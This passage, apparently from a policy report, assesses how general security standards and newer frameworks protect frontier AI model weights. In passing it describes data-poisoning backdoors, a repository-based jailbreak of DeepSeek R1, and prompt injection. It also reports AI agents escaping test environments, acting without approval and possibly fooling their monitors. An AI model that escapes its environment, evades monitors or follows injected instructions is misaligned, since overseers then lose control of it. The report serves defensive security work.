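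Perimeter inspection also keeps much of its value against theft, because stolen weights must eventually leave the building. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security sites can limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways. Being unable to see activity inside the cluster matters more for sabotage, and for the stage of a theft when the intruder is still gathering files. The perimeter is becoming harder to define, since companies now spread single training runs over several sites. Microsoft, for example, links data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables, so traffic that once stayed in one building now crosses long distances, where an attacker could try to intercept it.

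### The management plane and the firmware

A cluster has thousands of machines, so administrators control them all remotely through the management plane, which consists of controllers, firmware tools and scheduling software. Its most sensitive component is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on each server's motherboard. The BMC runs independently of the server's operating system and has its own network. Through the BMC, an administrator can switch the server off, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system loads.

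An attacker who takes over a BMC can do the same. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways to cross from the controller into the server. From there, an attacker may be able to alter the firmware that starts the machine. Malicious code in that firmware can survive wiping the operating system and replacing the hard drive, so the usual response of erasing and reinstalling an infected server may leave the intruder in place.

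The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management plane can spread across the whole cluster. It recommends treating this network as Tier 0, the few systems that give an attacker access to everything else if compromised. A lab could reach that conclusion through ISO/IEC 27001, which requires it to consider the systems in scope, or through the access controls in SP 800-53. But neither Annex A nor the CSF states that the management plane's obscure controllers may deserve stricter protection than the servers holding customer records.

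Accelerators, network cards and switches also run firmware, and the protections above it work only if all of it behaves correctly. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers corrupted a GPU's memory and badly reduced a model's accuracy. They also warn that an accelerator's memory may still hold traces of one job's data when the next job starts, a problem mainly for shared machines.

Organisations that follow general standards are expected to manage the risks from their suppliers. A hospital buying payroll software can refuse a vendor that won't answer its security questions, but a lab buying tens of thousands of accelerators has less choice. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, although Google, Amazon, AMD and others have competing designs.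 A lab can complete every supplier assessment correctly and still buy firmware it can't inspect, because it can't train its models without the accelerators.

### Checkpoints

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in a very large cluster fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failed machine can halt a run that lasts weeks. Labs therefore save checkpoints often. A lab that saved one every hour for three months would write more than 2,000. Even if it deleted most of them, it would need to keep some where the cluster could load them quickly.

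Security frameworks generally treat backups as a protection because a company that loses its main copy can restore another. A checkpoint protects a lab in the same way, but it is also a portable copy of the model, so keeping more checkpoints gives a thief more places to steal it from. Late checkpoints are nearly as valuable as the finished weights, and researchers may have broad access to them because they need to compare versions or restart experiments. An attacker could also alter a checkpoint and wait for the lab to resume training from it.

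The Foundation for American Innovation judges that existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoint integrity and access. Part of the problem is that a company classifying its data under a general standard will readily think of customer records and source code, but may overlook checkpoints. If nobody identifies them as critical data, the lab may apply the rules for temporary files. The Foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strict access and integrity controls, which a lab can do with existing tools.

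How to secure training without slowing research is less settled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, still lists security specifications for the training phase as work to be done, and says they must not harm researchers' productivity or training efficiency. Better recovery methods might help. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique that recomputes only the lost part of a step after a failure, so the run doesn't have to return to a checkpoint. A lab that relied on it could perhaps save fewer checkpoints.

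### Detecting an attack and stopping it

Security teams usually collect records from every machine and search them for unusual behaviour. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that methods that work in an ordinary company may not be feasible at a training cluster's data rates. Frequent faults probably make the search even harder. Some chips also produce wrong arithmetic without reporting an error, so a strange result may come from a defect, a bug or an attacker.

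When the team finds something suspicious, the standard advice is to isolate the affected machines and investigate. In a training cluster, isolating a few machines can stop thousands of others, and lost computing time is expensive, so a manager has a strong reason to let the run continue when an alert is doubtful. The general standards require a process for handling incidents, but they do not specify what evidence justifies stopping a training run or who may order it. The Foundation found no common vocabulary even for events such as weight theft or checkpoint manipulation, and recommends that labs write a response plan for each.

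Audits can also become outdated quickly. An auditor who checks a sample of access rights in March learns little about a cluster that the lab has reconfigured by June. Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI data centres need automatic, continuous records of who accessed which data, because traditional audits only show controls at one point in time. ISO/IEC 27001 requires companies to monitor their own controls between audits, but lets them decide how often.

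### Emanations and physical attack

In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures signals such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic field, and may be able to work out what the chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies such signals for a regulatory purpose, to tell from outside what kind of job a chip is running. It draws on 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings of the power use of NVIDIA's H200 accelerator. The recordings cover seventeen open models and twenty-five kinds of work unrelated to AI.

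Identifying a job through a side channel is far easier than reading a model's weights, and copying terabytes that way would be very slow. But an encryption key can be as short as 256 bits, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only the key. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Outsiders find this hard to check because the makers keep their designs secret.

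The general standards cover physical security, and every serious data centre has guards and locked doors. But the Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards rarely require adequate protection against emanations outside classified facilities. It also flags the industrial systems that run power and cooling. IAPS adds that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report's prediction that China would delay replacement parts after an attack on a data centre's equipment. Because of that risk, a lab worried about state attackers has to plan for repairs as well as break-ins.

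### Weaknesses in the model itself

All the gaps so far concern the machines around the model. The model also has weaknesses that come from its training, and these fit badly into the usual routine of finding a flaw, patching it and closing the case.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) examines generative AI systems component by component, from the training data to the user interface. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of which differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. An ordinary flaw is a coding mistake that programmers can usually correct, whereas many AI vulnerabilities arise from the data, the model's design and the goals of training. These vulnerabilities can persist across versions, and developers can often patch them only in part.

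Alhajjar and colleagues rate training data as the greatest overall risk and user-facing interfaces as another major exposure. They recommend treating some of these weaknesses as permanent risks, which a developer can limit by restricting what the system can do, recording where data came from and watching for abuse. They also want AI vulnerabilities added to global standards. They study generative AI in general, so their ranking doesn't show that poisoned data is a greater danger to a frontier lab than stolen weights.

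Data poisoning is the clearest example of the mismatch. System integrity controls are designed to detect unauthorised changes, such as malware or altered code. In a poisoning attack, the lab runs the training job on its own machines with data its staff selected, so no unauthorised change takes place. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) add in *AI Integrity* that the poison ends up in the model's learned behaviour, where no tool can flag it as it would a modified line of code.

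An attacker may be able to compromise a model without access to the lab's systems. Banerjee and Aarne describe how in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Restricting access to the lab's systems would not have prevented this, though better data filtering might have.

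An attacker may need to poison only a small amount of training data. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with model size, which suggests that a similar number could poison much larger models. However, the models tested were much smaller than frontier models, and a test trigger is simpler than a lasting loyalty to a foreign state. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are incapable of such loyalty.

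Models that read text can also follow instructions in it, so an attacker can hide commands in a document or web page that the model will process. This is called prompt injection. An article from a commercial partner of The Hacker News, a security news site, compares it with SI-10, the control in SP 800-53 on checking inputs. Security teams usually apply SI-10 by filtering out suspicious symbols and known patterns of attack code, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence. That technical point is sound. The article also claims that organisations which fully met the CSF and ISO/IEC 27001 still suffered AI-related breaches, but it names none of them and describes no audit, so it does not show that compliance failed.

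Prompt injection threatens model weights once labs give AI agents access to their internal systems. Access controls grant permissions to an identity on the assumption that whoever uses it is acting on their own intentions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no identity system checks whether an agent's actions match what its user wanted. It describes an incident at Meta in March 2026, when an agent posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval. An employee followed the guidance and exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours.

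### How a lab could pass its audit and leave its weights exposed

Besides the omissions from the standards' lists described above, ISO/IEC 27001 gives a lab enough freedom to leave its most serious risk untreated. Suppose a lab sells access to a chatbot and wants a certificate to show business customers, but trains its models on a separate research cluster.

The lab excludes the research cluster from the scope, which also excludes the checkpoints and most of the researchers. The finished model's weights are still in scope because the servers that handle customers' questions hold copies of them, so the lab has to address theft in its risk assessment. It records that a foreign intelligence service might steal the deployed weights, rates this as severe but unlikely, and accepts the risk.

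| Step | What the lab does | What it omits | Why the standard allows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers only the customer product | The training cluster and checkpoints | It sets no minimum scope |
| Risk criteria | Measures damage by the cost to the company | Most of the harm to outsiders | The company sets its own criteria |
| Risk assessment | Rates theft by a state as unlikely | Any test against a defined attacker | It names no attacker that a company must consider |
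| Risk treatment | Pays for controls against criminals | Defences that might stop a state | The risk owner may accept what remains |
| Statement of Applicability | Gives reasons for every Annex A control it includes or excludes | Specific protection for weights and management controllers | Annex A does not list these, so the lab has no exclusion to justify |
| Audit | Shows records and working controls | An attempt to steal the weights | It requires no such attempt |

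An auditor could still report a nonconformity if the lab's own criteria forbade it to accept severe risks, or if the risk owner had never signed the acceptance. An experienced auditor might also ask why the lab considers a state attack unlikely when its competitors are hiring former intelligence officers. The lab would have to give a reasoned answer, but it wouldn't have to convince the auditor that its defenses would stop an intelligence service.

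The lab would have to reassess its risks before releasing a much more capable model. It could then raise its risk estimate and pay for stronger defences, or repeat its earlier reasoning and keep the certificate. Customers who read the scope statement would learn that it excluded the research cluster, but they could not tell from the certificate that the lab had accepted the risk of theft by a state, because that decision is recorded in internal documents.

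Other common credentials would not necessarily reveal it either. The lab could write a CSF profile for the same product and declare the same risk appetite. It could also obtain a SOC 2 report on that product, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. *Traccia* (2026), a paper on collecting compliance evidence, notes that SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 define processes for an organisation but provide no way to obtain technical evidence about a particular product.

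### Would a proper risk assessment close the gaps?

Defenders of the general standards can reply that this lab simply did the required risk assessment badly. A lab that did it honestly would list its weights and checkpoints among its most valuable assets, recognize that states have the motive and means to steal them, and find that ordinary controls leave a large risk. It could then adopt stronger measures from any source, including RAND's benchmarks. As its models became more capable, the consequences of theft would grow, and each new assessment would show a need for more protection. On this view, the standards can keep up with rising risk without a committee having to predict what a lab will need in five years.

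The argument has merit, since ISO/IEC 27001 allows a careful lab to isolate its management network, guard its checkpoints and fill every other gap on the Foundation's list. A fixed list of measures for today's clusters could also go out of date within a few generations of chips, and a lab that has not done basic security work would gain little from a more specialised standard. Researchers who want more than the general standards for AI still tend to build on them. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) treats ISO/IEC 27001 as a foundation to which developers should add AI-specific controls. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes using existing standards one of its main recommendations for data centres.

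But the defence depends on the word "properly", and the general standards do little to define it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that AI frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 require organisations to assess risk without prescribing how. ISO/IEC 27001 gives more procedural detail, but it also leaves the scales and thresholds to the company. Two competent teams can therefore follow the rules and still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of how likely a state attack is. The public record of state thefts is too thin to show which estimate is better.

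Even a company that assesses its own risk perfectly can spend too little on security from society's point of view. Suppose the theft of a model would cost a lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that stronger controls would cost $150 million a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The controls would save the lab an expected $80 million a year, less than they cost, so a lab that counted only its own losses would accept the risk. They would save everyone else an expected $800 million a year. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever outsiders bear a large enough share of the harm.

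Several policy organisations believe that market incentives lead AI companies to spend too little on security. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest because they do not bear all the costs of a breach, including harm to national security and to competitors. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls the weakness of AI companies against sophisticated attackers "a clear market failure". Neither gives a measured estimate of the harm to others, and labs have their own reasons to spend heavily, since a lab whose weights were stolen would also lose its lead over competitors. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that one exists if a stolen model could help someone attack third parties.

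Other industries have faced the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry bodies set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The regimes impose common requirements, check compliance and penalise companies that fall short. Mitch and colleagues expect a purely voluntary approach to AI security to provide the least protection and be adopted unevenly. They expect strict government standards to impose the heaviest costs, and warn that excessive requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms.

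A required minimum level of security would prevent a lab from accepting the risk of theft by a particular class of attacker merely because the defence cost more than the company expected to lose. It would not guarantee that the defence worked. IAPS concedes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, which have stricter rules than any private lab.

ISO/IEC 27001 could accommodate an externally set security minimum without being amended. The standard already requires a lab to consider the requirements of interested parties. If a government or a large customer required the lab to withstand a defined attacker, the lab would have to consider that demand, and its auditor could ask how the lab had dealt with it. A lab that faces no such demand can still set its own minimum.

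## How have the general standards been adapted to AI?

A lab that wants to set its own minimum can draw on several documents that adapt the general standards to AI. NIST is writing a profile of the CSF that ranks the framework's outcomes for AI and adds advice on achieving them. It is also writing overlays for SP 800-53, which pick controls from the catalogue and adjust them to particular kinds of AI system. The profile helps a security manager decide what to work on first, while the overlays are closer to instructions for the engineers who do the work. Other standards bodies have written new documents for AI instead of adjusting old ones.

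Most of this material is written for organisations that use AI, and little of it for those that build the most capable models. None of it specifies how capable an attacker a lab must be able to stop. Three US agencies came closest in guidance they published in October 2026, where they told labs to expect their own AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

### The Cyber AI Profile

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), from NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025. They rate each of the 106 subcategories of CSF 2.0 for three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, including the data and machine-learning infrastructure they depend on. "Defend" covers using AI in an organisation's own security work, such as sorting through alerts. "Thwart"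 covers preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails. A lab that wants to protect its model weights will mostly need the Secure ratings.

A rating of 1 means high priority, 2 moderate and 3 "foundational", which the document says does not mean low. It describes the ratings as subjective and allows organisations to raise or lower them to suit their needs and risk tolerance. Where it lists no considerations specific to AI, it says that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

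GV.RM-02, the outcome on risk appetite, is a good example of what the profile adds. Megas and colleagues keep the CSF's wording, which lets each organisation set its own appetite, and add that organisations need to reconsider their tolerance for AI risks often because methods of attack and defence keep changing. They rate the outcome 2 for Secure and Defend, and advise organisations to include AI-specific risks in their formal statements. They rate it 1 for Thwart because new AI-enabled attacks may require new levels of tolerance.

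A lab that followed this entry would cover the theft of model weights in its risk appetite statement and revisit the subject as its models improved. The profile makes the lab decide more often and more explicitly how much risk to accept, but still sets no limit on that amount.

Other entries suit a company that uses AI better than one that builds it. The outcome on knowing which services the organisation depends on (GV.OC-05) is rated 1 under Secure. The advice is to identify the business outcomes that rely on AI and make sure users can tell when the AI makes a mistake. A hospital with an AI tool for reading scans would benefit from that, but a lab already knows that its business relies on AI. Training data comes up in the entry on legal requirements (GV.OC-03), which is rated 3 under Secure and includes a note that the law on AI training is still changing. The description of Secure also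 includes a warning that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data, which makes them hard to fix.

Megas and colleagues' list of intended readers begins with organisations using AI of any kind and ends with developers. Their examples under Secure are restaurants that forecast demand, insurers that set premiums, power grids that balance loads, and offices that summarise email. They leave "AI" undefined so that the profile stays useful as the field changes. Advice broad enough to suit a restaurant can't go far into the problems of a training cluster. The section on Thwart describes deepfakes, AI-written malware and agents that carry out several stages of an attack by themselves, but it doesn't set a level of attack that any organisation must be able to stop.

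The profile is also unfinished. Megas and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026, and NIST held a workshop that month and three online sessions in April and May. In August, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, which covers participants' discussions of how to keep the profile stable over time and the need for consistent terms, among other topics. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page was renamed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", according to NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

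### Control overlays for AI systems

NIST plans five volumes of Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS): an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. In an overlay, NIST can select controls from its catalogue, modify their wording, fill in their blanks or add guidance for a particular application, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*.

The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. NIST (2026) prepared it for its January workshop. The outline covers two uses, predicting equipment failure and screening job applicants. NIST worked through 11 controls as examples and named 48 more that it might include, including penetration testing.

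Least privilege, AC-06 in the catalogue, means giving people and programs only the access they need for their tasks. NIST's overlay leaves the rule unchanged and adds a discussion of how to apply it to AI. The rule should cover models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as staff. Each training pipeline, and each service that runs a model, should have a unique identity, and its accounts should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. At a frontier lab, the account running a training job could then read its own data and write its own checkpoints, but could not open the weights of last year's model. An engineer could reach the same result from the original control, but might not think to restrict a training job.

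NIST's treatment of exfiltration, SC-07(10), fits a frontier lab much less well. The moderate baseline doesn't include this control, so the overlay adds a protection that many organisations would otherwise lack, but the outline applies it only to a model's deployment and maintenance. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, where ordinary IT measures may prevent it. NIST is mainly concerned with attackers who use the running system to extract information about the model or its training data, and it suggests tests for this.

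This assumption is reasonable for a company that predicts pump failures. If NIST carried it over to the volume for developers, the control against theft would be missing from the phase when a frontier lab accumulates the most checkpoints.

All 11 worked examples add discussion, but none changes what the control requires. One of them, on vulnerability scanning (RA-05), also proposes how often to scan, which the catalogue leaves to organisations. NIST would have them scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and otherwise at intervals that each organisation still sets from its own risk assessment.

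NIST also assumes that a breach of the AI system would have a moderate impact and that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place. The government defines a moderate impact as serious harm and a high impact as severe or catastrophic harm. Few people who worry about the theft of frontier models would rate its impact as moderate. NIST says it will revisit the assumption in light of comments.

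The volume on security controls for AI developers has the most to offer a frontier lab. NIST wants it to link SP 800-53 controls to two earlier publications. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) identifies the parts of a model most critical to security and good practices for securing them. The other is a NIST draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models powerful enough to do serious harm if misused. NIST lists model weights and training data among the components that the overlays as a whole will address, so the developers' volume could fill some of the gaps in the SP 800-53 catalogue.

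NIST has not yet published a draft of that volume, and the project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it promised drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. In early December the January outline was still the newest document on the project page. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and organisations will not be required to follow it.

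### Standards from ISO, ETSI and the Cloud Security Alliance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, so a frontier lab and a bank that uses a chatbot can be certified to the same standard. Security is one of many subjects it covers, along with others such as fairness and transparency.

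For a frontier lab, the most useful addition in ISO/IEC 42001 is the impact assessment. The standard requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 allows it to measure damage mainly by the harm to itself. A lab that took this requirement seriously would have to consider what harm people could do with a stolen model. The lab would still decide how much of that harm to accept and what the certificate covers.

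ISO/IEC 27090 covers only security threats specific to AI systems, such as poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model, and explains how to address them. It was still a draft in 2025. It is a guidance document with no requirements, so auditors cannot certify a lab against it.

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, issued baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in 2025 and has since turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements grew out of a UK government code of practice. Their 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, with separate duties for developers, the companies that operate AI systems and those responsible for the data. Developers must, for instance, keep dedicated environments for development and tuning, separated by technical controls. That requirement is more specific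 about development than anything in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. But the standard is a baseline for AI in general, and ETSI does not issue certificates itself.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2025) has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It divides responsibilities between cloud providers, model developers, companies that build applications on the models, and customers. The Alliance has matched its controls to nine categories of threat, including model theft. A company can publish a self-assessment against the matrix in the Alliance's public registry, and a higher tier of the scheme builds on ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The tier matters because a self-assessment is only the company's own account of its controls.

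### When the lab's own model is the insider

All of these documents treat an AI system mainly as something to protect. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary "key practices" for cases where the AI system causes the breach. The practices apply while a lab trains or tests AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the agencies were thinking particularly of agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". Of the government documents described here, only this one is aimed mainly at frontier developers.

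It followed a summer in which several labs reported that models had escaped their test environments. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The co-founder thinks the number is most likely over 80, based on lab reports and documented instances. A security vendor has an interest in a high count, but the labs' own disclosures show that the problem is real.

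The practices refer to CSF 2.0 throughout, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review. They also build on *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), itself a CSF profile. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST also drew on its own experience of testing frontier models securely.

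The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a system, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself, and the victim may be the lab or someone else. An agent can cause harm without hacking, for example by contacting outsiders or moving money without permission. The agencies also define near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

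An agent like this is an insider, because the lab gave it access. Many of the usual measures against insiders don't work on it. A lab can't check its references or threaten it with prosecution, and thousands of copies of it may run at once. But a lab can record every command an agent issues and confine it to a computer that exists for only one task, which few employees would tolerate.

The practices call for labs to give each agent only the access it needs and to route its network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only approved destinations. Labs should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies advise designing these controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Security teams therefore have to look for weaknesses that no employee would have the time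 or motive to find.

Monitoring should cover the model, the software through which it acts, the machine it runs on and the network. Labs should place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them, outside the areas where it is supposed to work. They should also protect the monitors from the agent, whose output may contain text designed to fool them. If an alarm is real, the lab should automatically shut down the agent's run, pause similar agents, and cancel any credentials the agent obtained. During the investigation, people should verify the key facts and cross-check them with a model from a different family.

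The agencies call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. The general standards are less specific and leave each company to decide when to interrupt a training run. But the agencies don't specify how much evidence justifies a shutdown, so labs still have to judge ambiguous alerts themselves.

After an incident, the lab has to preserve the model's weights, checkpoints and test environments as they were at the time so that investigators can examine them, and its security team has to protect each extra copy from theft. The lab also has to correct the model carefully, because simply penalising the behaviour that its monitors caught may teach the model to avoid the monitors. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.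 Before restarting, the lab should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

The definition excludes some incidents that a lab would worry about. If an attacker manipulates an agent by prompt injection, or has planted a hidden trigger in the model, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed. The co-founder of Mitiga objects to this exclusion, and also to the list of things to monitor, which omits the identity systems that hold agents' accounts and access tokens. The distinction has some logic, because existing guidance already covers attacks by outsiders. But a lab that sees an agent copying files won't know at first whether anyone told it to, and has to stop the copying either way. A restricted network connection works equally well in both cases.

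NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance with a part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop had warned that AI agents may fail faster than people can respond.

The agencies leave the final decision to the company, whose senior leaders should start or resume a training run only if they are satisfied with the risk, much as a risk owner accepts residual risk under ISO/IEC 27001. The agencies recommend that labs work with independent outside auditors and evaluators on their controls and monitoring, but labs don't have to pass an audit before starting a run.

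### Where the coverage is thin

*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described three ways to look for gaps. A functional approach starts from the kinds of activity an organisation needs, as the CSF does with its six functions. A lifecycle approach assigns security work to each stage of a model's development and use. A threat-based approach starts from the techniques attackers use. IAPS advised labs and policymakers to begin with the functional approach, because suitable frameworks already existed, and to develop databases of attack techniques and a detailed lifecycle for frontier models for later use.

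| Document | Written mainly for | Outside certificate | Closest approach | Attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Any organisation that uses or develops AI | No | Functional | None set |
| SP 800-53 overlays (in preparation) | Users of AI, with a volume planned for developers | No | Lifecycle and threat-based | None set |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Yes | Functional | None set |
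| ISO/IEC 27090 | Organisations that develop or use AI | No | Threat-based | None set |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and those responsible for data | Not from ETSI | Lifecycle | None set |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud providers, model developers, application builders and customers | Through the Alliance's higher tier | Functional and threat-based | None set |
| October 2026 key practices | Labs that train or test highly capable agents | No | Functional | The lab's own agents, at no stated level of skill |

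The functional approach is the furthest developed, as IAPS recommended. A lab that used both the draft profile and the October practices would have advice on every kind of activity, from governance to recovery. Much of it would be general, but the lab would be unlikely to overlook an entire area.

Coverage is weaker for training, the stage that matters most to a frontier lab, than for the rest of the lifecycle. NIST labels each control in its outline with the phases to which it applies. Nine of the 11 worked examples apply to training, but those on exfiltration and denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unusable, do not. The October practices partly fill the exfiltration gap by restricting how agents can copy weights during training and evaluation, but they don't cover a human employee copying the same checkpoint.

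The threat-based work has a similar gap. NIST built the outline by matching controls to its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most of which work through a model's training data or its inputs and outputs. Copying the weights from a storage server is ordinary theft, so a method that starts from this taxonomy may give it too little attention.

A list of techniques also leaves out the attacker's resources, which distinguish RAND's five classes. A database of techniques would record a bribe from a criminal gang the same way as one from an intelligence service. A lab could therefore have a control against every technique in these documents and still not know whether those controls would stop the intelligence service.

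## What do the standards written for frontier labs demand?

Two documents from 2026 set out controls chosen to stop particular kinds of attacker. RAND wrote a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with frontier labs, drafted one for SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The controls in both come from NIST SP 800-53. Neither document covers SL4, so a lab that wants to stop more routine state operations still has to work from RAND's 2024 benchmarks.

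### RAND's standard for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) lists 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, roughly a quarter of the catalogue or less. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for a lab to introduce in stages over six to twelve months, but this is a planning estimate that depends heavily on the lab's starting point. A lab that already follows SP 800-53 for its government customers would have some of the controls in place.

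In 2024 RAND said that its benchmarks were not a standard, but a numbered list of controls is much closer to one. An assessor can check which of the 262 controls each lab has implemented and compare the results. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are harder to compare, because two certified labs may have chosen quite different controls.

Under ISO/IEC 27001, a lab identifies its own risks and then looks for controls. RAND instead starts with a list of attack vectors, so a lab can't leave one out just because its managers overlooked it or considered it unlikely.

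Bribery, which RAND rated in 2024 as likely to work for an OC3 attacker, illustrates how an attack vector leads to controls. Several entries in the SP 800-53 catalogue would help:

- Dual authorisation, AC-3(2), means that one bribed employee can't copy the weights alone.
- An insider threat programme, PM-12, brings together staff from several disciplines. NIST notes that some insider crimes follow long-running conflicts at work, which personnel records may reveal and network logs will not.
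- Exfiltration prevention, SC-7(10), requires the organisation to block unauthorised copying and to test whether the block works.

The same three controls would also help against an attacker who had stolen an employee's password. Defending against an attack vector usually takes several controls, most of which also work against other vectors.

An ordinary corporate programme might address bribery with a code of conduct, a background check and the threat of dismissal. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 went well beyond that, for example by including attack tests by an elite outside team. But a lab at SL3 is not preparing for planted employees or armed break-ins.

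### The SL5 draft and its attacker

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. Its team includes Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people contribute to the technical work, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but state that being named does not mean they endorse the contents. No lab has committed to the standard by taking part.

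Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls in 10 families. The draft has far fewer controls than RAND's SL3 standard because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

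The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A lab that needs different chips in 2028 has to order them years earlier, so the draft concentrates on work that has to start early.

The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, a state operation with about 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. The main intended user is a lab close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so a network with no outside connections is easier to accept.

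The draft's protections apply to "covered models", their inputs and outputs, and the research and software that would help someone build a similar model. The lab sets the capability thresholds above which a model counts as covered. A lab that set its thresholds too high could leave a dangerous model outside the scheme, much as it could leave a research cluster outside the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

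### A network inside a network

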